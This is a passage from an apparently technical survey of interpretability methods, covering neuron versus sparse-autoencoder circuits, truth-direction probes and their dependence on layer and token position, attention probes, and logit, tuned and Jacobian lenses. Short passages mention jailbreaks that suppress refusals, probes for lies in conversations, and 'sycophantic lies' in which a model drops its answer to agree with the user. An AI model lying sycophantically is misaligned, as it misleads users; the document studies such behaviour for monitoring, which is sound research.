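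With this method, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, an attribution method that treats the attention weights, the divisor in the normalization and SiLU's multiplier as constants when computing slopes. This makes the estimate less noisy, and RelP needs only one backward pass through the model instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the size gap with SAE features closed.

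Two hundred neurons is a tiny fraction of the total, because the same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. "The secretaries near the cars" takes six tokens, including the start-of-text marker, which makes 2.75 million neurons. But the paper's test ablates only the kind of unit being compared, so the attention blocks keep running normally. The 200 neurons account for what the MLP blocks contribute to agreement, while attention carries the information that the subject is plural from "secretaries" to the end of the sentence.

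### How much of the reversal came from the site

The factor of 100 is entirely due to the site, since the attribution method, model and sentences were the same for both sites. Changing the method closed the remaining gap, from "somewhat larger than SAE circuits" to "about the same". Arora and colleagues don't put a number on that last step, so we can't calculate what percentage of the reversal came from each change. The percentages would also depend on which change was made first. RelP also improved the faithfulness of circuits built from MLP outputs and the residual stream, so some of its benefit isn't specific to neurons.

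The site effect looks robust. It was again about 100-fold in Gemma-2-2B, and circuits of MLP activations were also much smaller in Gemma-2-9B. It persisted in Llama when the researchers found circuits without comparing the original sentences to altered versions. They hypothesize that the privileged basis is the reason. Attribution scores were more spread out among MLP activations, with more extreme values, which is consistent with this hypothesis because a few units could then account for more of the effect.

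One reason for caution about the small circuits, raised in a comment on the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, is that effects can cancel when a test ablates huge numbers of units at once. Suppose three neurons add 4, 5 and −5 to the logit difference. A circuit containing only the first has perfect faithfulness and completeness, yet ablating either of the others by itself would change the result by 5. The commenter suspected a problem like this in recent neuron work but had not checked. Arora and colleagues' procedure makes it less likely because it ranks units one by one and doesn't search for sets that happen to cancel, but effects could still cancel among the millions of ablated units.

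An SAE never rebuilds its input perfectly, so SAE circuits usually include error nodes, which hold whatever the SAE missed. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* notes that these nodes let through information that no feature represents. Arora and colleagues allowed error nodes in the SAE circuits they compared with neuron circuits. Each error node counts as one unit but is a vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama, so counting units understates the size of SAE circuits. Neurons did well in the comparison even with this advantage for SAEs.

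A small circuit is easier to study only if its units mean something. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons in a 500-unit circuit for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject, many middle-layer neurons responded to whether the noun was plural. At the last word, neurons in very late layers responded to whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. They also traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. The hand-picking makes this circuit look tidier than the full set of 257 would. More convincingly, steering a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such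 questions.

### Does each neuron have one job?

Cammarata makes a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata, who took part in the early research on polysemantic neurons, now thinks the field misread the evidence for superposition, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Some of its evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first studied these questions. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. For language models, the essay gives a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had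 one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay counts this as one job that grew offshoots, but a stricter judge could count two. The percentages also depend on how weak an activation has to be before the judge ignores it, and Cammarata says the number is only a rough indication.

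Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, provide more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, because a description like "Colorado" would separate articles about Denver from almost anything. Separating them from articles about Utah would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

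inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons: 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Goodfire tested, the 7.8% of neurons that remained left out a shared expert that is always on. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

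These numbers are compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons because they measure different things. In inneratom-ai's study, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters needed 105,000 to 170,000 neurons per token to keep nearly all their predictions intact. The 200 neurons only have to preserve a preference for one form of a verb over another. A model can use few neurons for one narrow question even though it needs many to process any given token.

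Another problem raised in the post is that neurons in an expert look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai tested two mixture-of-experts models and found that the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

Researchers can also interpret a neuron by what it writes instead of what makes it fire. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, its column of the down-projection, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model toward the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic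 when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John, but its output has a single function. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

So conclusions about a neuron can depend on whether one examines its inputs or its outputs, and on which texts one uses. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behavior in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in those situations.

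### The case for learned features

Even if most neurons are interpretable, a single concept can be spread over many of them, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might gather it into one feature. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Mueller and colleagues write that features from well-trained SAEs are typically easier to interpret than neurons, but they doubt that anyone can yet measure this reliably.

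Labeled data still helps with detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without any training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than trained classifiers, though they steered models about as well as trained methods.

The choice of units can affect how well a classifier sorts reasoning errors. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, gave Qwen3-8B hard mathematics problems and took one failed attempt at each. They used classifiers to distinguish problems beyond the model's ability from solvable problems where the attempt went wrong at some step. Classifiers that used only the text and output probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.666. The same kind of classifier scored 0.646 on the model's hidden states and 0.721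 on features from transcoders, sparse models trained to imitate MLP blocks. A researcher who tested only the hidden states would have concluded that the model's internals were no help.

This is weaker evidence for learned features than it appears. The classifier had 983,040 transcoder features but only 24,576 hidden-state coordinates, and Subhnil and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the gap. The data processing also favored the transcoders, because it set negative values to zero and then made each coordinate binary. That suits sparse features, which are zero or positive anyway. But the residual stream has no privileged basis, so the sign of a coordinate has no particular meaning, and zeroing the negative values discards half the coordinate's range. An ordinary linear probe would have been a fairer test. Subhnil and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that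 probes on SAE features did no better on average than ordinary probes across 113 datasets.

### Learned features belong to a site

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from the vectors at one site, and its weights fit the scale and directions of those vectors. The statement "the model has a feature for sarcasm" is therefore a claim about the site where the SAE was trained, such as the MLP output at layer 12. An SAE trained on the residual stream at the same layer could split that feature in two or lack it.

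A transcoder uses two sites, the input and the output of an MLP block. It computes a long sparse vector of features from the normalized copy $v$ that enters the block, then uses those features to predict the block's output $m^{(i)}$. Its features therefore describe a step of computation rather than the contents of one vector, as an SAE's do.

Researchers can easily apply a transcoder to the wrong vector. Subhnil and colleagues compared layers to choose which ones to probe, using hidden states and, in a separate set of curves, transcoder features. For the transcoder curves, they used the residual stream before normalization as input, although the transcoders were trained on vectors taken after normalization. Both vectors have the same length, so the code ran normally. Subhnil and colleagues disclose the mismatch, warn that the curves don't describe the transcoders at their training site, and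 base no result on the curves.

A feature that reads normalized vectors can fire when it shouldn't if it is applied to the raw residual stream. Suppose the feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1-v_2-1)$, where the threshold of 1 suits only the scale of the normalized vectors, and the residual stream is (8, 6). Its root mean square is 7.07, so the normalized copy is (1.13, 0.85) if all the learned factors are 1. On the normalized copy, the ReLU's input is 0.28 − 1 = −0.72, so the feature stays at zero. On the raw stream, the input is 2 − 1 = 1, so the feature fires.

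Even at the right site, learned features can miss much of the model's activity. The transcoders in this study explained 37% to 56% of the variance in the 8B model's MLP outputs, depending on the layer. If no transcoder feature matches a concept, the concept may still be in the part of the output that the transcoder did not reproduce.

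## Choosing the layer and the token position

Researchers often fix a probe's layer and token position at the start, such as layer 12 and the last token, and then draw conclusions about the whole model. Those conclusions can depend heavily on the choice, as the dispute over truth directions shows. A truth direction is a direction in the residual stream that separates the vectors of true statements from those of false ones. Researchers disagree about whether a model has a single truth direction that works for every kind of statement.

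### Three claims about truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for a general truth direction. To choose where to probe, they gave Meta's 40-layer LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended by stating that Chicago is in Canada and asking whether this was true. They patched in residual stream vectors from a run that named Toronto instead. The verdict changed when they patched at the city's name, at the statement's last word and period, or at the end of the prompt. They trained their probes on layer 15 activations at the period. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about Spanish-English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

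Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found one direction that separates true statements from false ones whatever the wording, and another that depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence contains a negation such as "not". Along the second direction, true statements score higher than false ones when affirmative and lower when negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of the two directions, which explains why earlier probes failed on sentences like "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". According to a LessWrong summary, a classifier that takes polarity into account classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy.

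Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that the direction separating correct from incorrect answers differs between tasks. They trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and most probes did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on.

| Study | What is true or false | Main model | Layer | Token |
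|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Statements in the prompt | LLaMA-2-13B | 15 of 40 | Final period |
| Bürger and colleagues | Statements in the prompt | LLaMA-3-8B | 12 of 32 | Last token |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 of 28, also 21 | Stop token, also the one before |

The first two studies took activations from the same relative depth, three eighths of the way up the model, and their findings disagree less than their titles suggest. Marks and Tegmark also found that affirmative and negated statements about cities separate along different directions in some layers, and that training a probe on both kinds improves it. Neither study's main results show how the directions change with depth.

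### A probe at every layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token, at every layer of four models. Two were Llama models and two were Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The nine tasks differ in how many steps it takes to check a statement.

| Task | What the statement contains | Probes trained and tested on the same task (Llama-3.1-8B) |
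|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact: "The city of Paris is in France." | Near perfect from layer 4 |
| F1 | One negated fact | Near perfect by the middle layers |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Near perfect by the middle layers |
| F3 | How many of two cities are in a country | Near perfect by the middle layers |
| F4 | The same count over five cities | Good only in later layers, about 0.8 |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Good only in later layers |
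| A1 | A sum with one operation: "37 + 15 = 52." | About 0.65 at layer 12, strong by layer 25 |
| A2, A3 | Two or three operations | Emerge late and overlap heavily even at layer 25 |

Someone who probed only layer 12 might conclude that the model knows geography but can hardly check a simple sum. At layer 25, however, the same kind of probe can detect whether the sum is correct. Probing a single layer therefore confuses whether the model can work something out with how early it does so.

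The results for negation are more surprising. Probes trained on plain facts (F0) were near perfect on other plain facts from layer 4. But when Poulis and colleagues tested those probes on negated facts, the AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning that the probes ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of sentence.

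An AUROC of 0 shows that the information is present, because reversing the probe's output would give an AUROC of 1. The early probes had learned something closely related to truth that changes sign when "not" appears.

The early direction seems to track whether the city and the country belong together, a "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark had suggested. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair a city with the right country, but only the first is true. Poulis and colleagues describe the direction as sentence polarity, but a probe that detected only polarity could not tell true plain statements from false ones, since none of them contain "not". Marks and Tegmark also measured how well truth correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement. The correlation was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones, so a probe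 that detects likely text would also reverse its classifications on negated statements.

### How two directions change places

A little algebra connects the results. Write $\tau=1$ for a true statement and $\tau=-1$ for a false one, and $p=1$ for an affirmative sentence and $p=-1$ for a negated one. In the two-dimensional account, the part of the vector that depends on truth is

$$\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

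where $t_G$ is the general direction and $t_P$ the polarity-dependent one. For affirmative sentences, truth therefore lies along $t_G+t_P$, and for negated sentences along $t_G-t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the cosine between these two combined directions is

$$\frac{\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2}{\|t_G\|^2+\|t_P\|^2}$$

When $t_P$ is longer, the cosine is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative statements gives reversed answers on negated ones. When the two are equally long, the cosine is 0 and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. When $t_G$ is longer, the probe transfers to negated statements.

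Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction accounts for in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction had a share of about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. If the shares are proportional to squared lengths, the cosine is −0.28/0.48, or about −0.6, which fits the reversed verdicts. At layer 12, both shares were about 0.33, so the cosine is about 0. By layer 16, the general direction had the larger share, and the polarity-dependent direction's share was shrinking.

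Three researchers could therefore study the same model with the same sentences and reach three different conclusions. At layer 7, the first would find that "truth" probes detect something other than truth and fail on negation. At layer 12, the second would find that truth has two dimensions of equal importance. At layer 25, the third would find one direction that works for both plain and negated facts. Each would be wrong to generalize a correct finding about one layer to the whole model.

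Bürger and colleagues also used layer 12 for LLaMA-3-8B, a close relative of this model. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional result describes a transition in the model's processing, not a lasting property of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark's appendix supports this interpretation. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for plain and negated statements about cities are opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

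The result still holds at the layer where Bürger and colleagues measured it. By "universal" they meant that the same structure appears in several models, including one from the Gemma family. The variance shares come from a single 8B model and statements about cities. In that setting, about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and a third at layer 12, lies outside both directions, so even the two-dimensional account is incomplete.

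Model size may also matter. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements from six topics and tested them on negated ones. For each model, they used the layer with the largest variance between true and false statements relative to the variance within each group. The probes beat chance on no topic in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

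They used layers 12 and 13 for the 8B models, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so one would expect mixed results there. For the 70B model they used layer 33 of 80, at about the same relative depth, so the difference between the models is real at that depth. But a larger model might complete the transition in a smaller fraction of its layers. Comparing the models at every layer would show whether the 8B model catches up later.

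### What the layer doesn't explain

Choosing a later layer doesn't produce a direction that works for every task. At layer 25, a probe trained on counts over two cities (F3) scored only 0.57 on counts over five (F4), while a probe trained on F4 scored 0.82. A model can judge the two-city version without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country. When Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list, nearly all the drop in score came between two cities and three. The sentences also get longer as the tasks get harder, so length might contribute to the drop.

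The results of Azizian and colleagues are even harder to attribute to the layer, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated their experiments at 75% depth and at the last layer, at two token positions, and in three models. At 78% depth, Poulis and colleagues' probes for plain facts worked well on negated facts and on pairs of facts. The two studies therefore got different results at nearly the same depth.

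A more likely reason is that they measured different properties. The truth of "Paris is in France" depends on the world, while the correctness of a model's own answer also depends on the model's abilities. The signs of a mistake may also differ between tasks. A weak memory of a name could indicate a wrong trivia answer, while a slip in an intermediate step could indicate a wrong answer in mathematics. This explanation fits the finding that probes transferred between three datasets of general factual questions, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer.

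The word "orthogonal" also overstates how different the probes are. Azizian and colleagues call two probes nearly orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5. Their main model's vectors have 3,584 coordinates, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.017. A cosine of 0.4 would be about 24 standard deviations from zero, so probes with that cosine are much more similar than two random directions would be.

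Moreover, ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes will behave alike. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared it with a version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data. Suppose the variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is 99.1/100.9, or 0.98. The probes would rank almost all examples the same way, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies. In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the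 variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Low cosines are thus weak evidence for separate truth directions, and the failed transfer is much stronger evidence. Ying and colleagues also found failed transfer, reading only layer 33 and averaging over tokens. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. The training that turns a base model into a chat model causes part of this failure. In the 70B model, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth (all but ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version.

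A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist alongside specific ones. But a probe could do this even if the model had no general representation of truth. If each dataset had its own truth direction and hardly varied along the others, a probe whose weights were the sum of those directions would classify every dataset correctly. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, which fits this explanation. A more demanding test is to leave one kind of truth out of the training data. Their probes failed that test when trained on six datasets. Poulis and colleagues report that Liu, Chen and colleagues saw transfer improve when they trained on more than 40 datasets (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*,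 2024), so the number and variety of datasets may matter too.

### When no single layer is enough

Testing every layer separately assumes that at least one of them contains the whole property. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found a case where no single layer does. They trained small transformers on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. An observer's belief state is the set of probabilities that the observer can work out for the hidden states from the sequence. They used linear regression to look for these belief states in the residual stream.

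For one process, researchers recovered the belief states from the last layer alone. Another process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. For this process, the researchers recovered the belief states only when they concatenated the vectors from all layers.

The last layer can lack information that is present in earlier layers. Suppose the model knows that it has just read the first bit of a group of three. Whether that bit was 0 or 1, the next bit is equally likely to be either, so the two cases call for the same prediction. The vector after the last layer is used only to make that prediction, so training doesn't reward the model for keeping the cases distinct there. The model will need the first bit at the next position to predict the third, but attention can retrieve it from an earlier layer.

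A study that scored each layer separately would have concluded that the model only partly represents the belief states. Combining the layers also gives the regression more inputs, which can improve the fit even when the extra layers add no information, so the comparison needs held-out data.

In a large language model, the last layer's vector at each position only has to carry the information needed to predict the next token, so a property that matters several sentences later may be absent there but present in a middle layer.

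### Where in the text to read

Most truth studies read the last token because attention lets that position collect information from everything before it, though it may not have collected the property being studied. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested truth probes on conversations in which the assistant states a truth or a falsehood. In Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, probes trained on single statements worked fairly well when the conversation ended with the falsehood, but when small talk followed it, the probes did very poorly at every layer tested.

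The position where the probe reads fully explains this failure. In these models, each token's vector depends only on the tokens up to that point. Adding small talk after a falsehood therefore leaves the vector at the end of the falsehood unchanged, apart from rounding, and a probe that read that position would give the same result as before. The information is still in the model, but the last token now comes after the small talk.

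In practice, whoever monitors a model may not know which sentence is false. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens still read the last token, but they ended every conversation by asking, in fixed wording, whether it contained a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short conversations to long ones. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit comes from always reading after the same words. The rest presumably comes from prompting the model to gather the relevant information at the end. The accuracies are somewhat optimistic for a real monitor because the researchers centered the vectors separately for each format and topic, which requires knowing both in advance.

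Moving the probe by one or two tokens can also affect the result. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with a prompt that asked "Is the following correct?", gave the statement, and ended in "Answer:". For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles. They attribute this to the instruction, but their control experiments show that the position also matters. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", so that the probe was again applied at the statement's final period, the direction was close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a period made almost no difference.

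The instruction itself has some effect. When irrelevant text replaced the question before the statement but "Answer:" remained, the direction moved less. Only questions about correctness helped probes for sums with two operations transfer to facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96. The model seems to assess the statement differently when asked, and the assessment seems to appear after the cue to answer.

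Even the choice between a statement's last word and its period can affect what a researcher sees. Marks and Tegmark looked at the directions along which the vectors vary most. At the period, these directions separated true statements from false ones. At the last word, they sometimes grouped statements by the word itself, such as all those ending in "China". A probe at the last word could still work well, since it can use directions with less variation, but the property is harder to find there by inspection. The period isn't always the right place either, since patching showed that LLaMA-2-70B summarized statements about cities at the period but not statements about Spanish-English translations.

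For a model's own answers, the best position to probe is often in the middle of the response. Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes predict errors best at the tokens that contain the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, one of the oldest cities in the country". A probe at the end of the response can miss much of this signal. However, Orgad and colleagues also found that probes transferred poorly between datasets, so probing at a better position doesn't necessarily find a direction that generalizes.

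Different positions can also represent different properties. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read the hidden-state vectors of chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that open the model's turn. The vectors grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the second. Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, but some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) suppress the refusal while the vectors at the first position still represent the request as harmful. Someone who read only the second position might conclude that the model had failed to recognize the request as harmful.

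Measuring at generated tokens adds another complication, because the text itself can change from run to run. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran the same probes on three models while varying numerical precision and batch size. At the last prompt token, 0.076% of verdicts changed. At generated tokens, 12.9% changed where rounding differences had led the model to write different words. The probes were stable where the words matched, with fewer than 0.2% of verdicts changing.

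### One token or many

Researchers can avoid choosing a position by letting the probe choose. In its simplest form, an attention probe computes

$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(b+\sum_t \alpha_t W x_t\Big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot x_s}}$$

where $x_t$ is the vector at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ decides how much each token counts, and the matrix $W$ turns the weighted average into a score for each possible answer. With the weights $\alpha_t$ fixed, this is an ordinary linear probe on an average of tokens.

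In *Reasoning Theater*, such a probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers from part of its reasoning with 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe. Both figures are averages over all positions in the reasoning, so the linear probe had to predict the answer from each token alone, including commas and words like "the".

The linear probe's low score of 31.85% could be due to a signal that is present at only a few tokens. Suppose the signal is perfectly linear at a fraction $f$ of tokens and absent at the rest, where the probe guesses with 28% accuracy, the chance level given in the paper. The probe would then score $f+0.28(1-f)$, which equals 31.85% when $f$ is about 5%. An attention probe could find those tokens and score far higher, even if it read each one no better than the linear probe does. The researchers favor an explanation of this kind, in which the model updates its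 expected answer at particular tokens.

The two probes also differ in tuning, because the researchers tuned the training settings for the attention probe and then reused them for the linear one. The attention probe scored anywhere from 25% to 88%, depending mainly on the learning rate, so a properly tuned linear probe might do better. Two more probes would help separate the explanations. A linear probe on the plain average of all tokens would show how much of the difference comes from having many positions, and a linear probe at the tokens with the largest attention weights would show whether one well-chosen position is enough.

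The attention probe might also compute part of the answer itself. The random-label control discussed earlier cannot rule this out, because at most it shows that the test questions did not leak into the training data. The results by layer are better evidence against this possibility. Attention probes could predict the answer from layers 20 to 60 but did much worse in earlier layers, where they had access to the same tokens. If the probe could compute the answer from little more than the words, it should have succeeded in the early layers too.

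A layer where the probe fails may still contain the answer. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, probes at a few layers predicted the answer early in the reasoning, while those at most other layers failed. The researchers suspect that the probes' training was unstable, rather than that the layers really differ. It would be sensible to retrain the failed probes with other random seeds and learning rates before concluding that those layers lack the answer.

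## Translating a middle layer into words

A lens turns the vector at a middle layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no labels, unlike a probe, which can only look for a property the researcher has chosen in advance and has labels for. The conversion requires an assumption about how directions in that layer relate to directions in the last one, and this assumption varies between lenses.

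### Three lenses

Written as a formula, the logit lens reading of the residual stream after layer $i$ is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(r^{(i)})\big)$$

As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, the logit lens assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. This is plausible near the end of the network, where few blocks remain to change the residual stream. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, which the unembedding maps to "cat" and "dog", respectively. If an early layer represents cats in the second coordinate and later layers swap the two, an early vector of (0, 3) leads the model to output "cat", but the logit lens gives "dog".

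The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_i r^{(i)}+b_i)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_i$ and the offset $b_i$ until the lens matches the model's final predictions. In the example, $A_i$ would learn the swap. The method relies on one such correction per layer working for every text. But a correction trained to predict the output also learns what usually follows. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country where sushi originated. When a middle layer represents "Japan", the tuned lens may already give "Tokyo". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, found that the tuned lens does tend to "skip ahead" in this way.

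They proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead. It uses the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at layer $i$, averaged over 1,000 prompts, over positions $t$, and over the same and later positions $t'$:

$$J_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial r^{(i)}_{t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_i r^{(i)})\big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. Each entry of $J_i$ gives the average change in one final coordinate per small change in one coordinate at layer $i$. In the example, $J_i$ swaps the coordinates, so (0, 3) becomes (3, 0) and the lens gives "cat". The logit lens is the special case in which $J_i$ leaves every vector unchanged. The J-lens allows coordinates to differ between layers, but assumes that a direction's average effect across many contexts describes its effect in the current context.

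*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging derivatives and fitting a line give the same result when the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Suppose the later layers turn a number $x$ into $x^3$. If $x$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $x$ is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the line has a slope of 1. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects that real activations are far from Gaussian, so the proof may have little relevance to actual models.

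### Why an unreadable layer may not be empty

Lenses tend to work poorly in early layers. One reason is that averaging can cancel an effect. If a direction raises the logit of "bank" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the J-lens gives it no weight, although it matters every time. Ostrow and colleagues write the lens's response to a direction $v$ of length 1 as a product:

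$$\|J_i v\|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor is the average size of the direction's effect. The other two, which run from 0 to 1, measure how consistent the effect is across later token positions and across contexts. A direction with an effect of 10 and a context consistency of 0.05 scores at most 0.5, less than a perfectly consistent direction with an effect of 1. Yan and colleagues found that the lens's error in Qwen3-8B is larger in layers farther from the output.

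*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) clearly shows how a lens can miss content. Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, which passes its input through the same 48 layers four times. A J-lens aimed at the final state gave punctuation throughout the first three loops, but separate lenses aimed at the end of each loop gave meaningful words from the second loop on. Someone using only the first lens might conclude that the first three loops contain nothing meaningful.

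*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduces the R-lens, which computes the derivatives with simplifications like those in RelP, the attribution method that Arora and colleagues used to find small circuits of neurons. At the word "sushi" in a question about Japan's capital, the R-lens gives "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't until layer 14. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", the R-lens gives "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. The post concludes that early layers clearly contain such concepts.

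Another explanation is possible, because any averaged derivative includes the effect of later layers on a vector. If later layers turn "sushi" into "Japan" in most contexts, a lens could give "Japan" at layer 2 even if the vector there represents only the word "sushi". The post's ablations are better evidence. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept from the first half of the layers usually reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens direction. So early layers contain something that matters for the answer, but it may be information that later layers use to work out "Japan" rather than "Japan" itself.

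### Can a model tell that someone has altered its activations?

Lens readings can also contradict a model's answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added concept directions to the activations of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The models noticed it about 20% of the time. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues adapted the experiment to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers.

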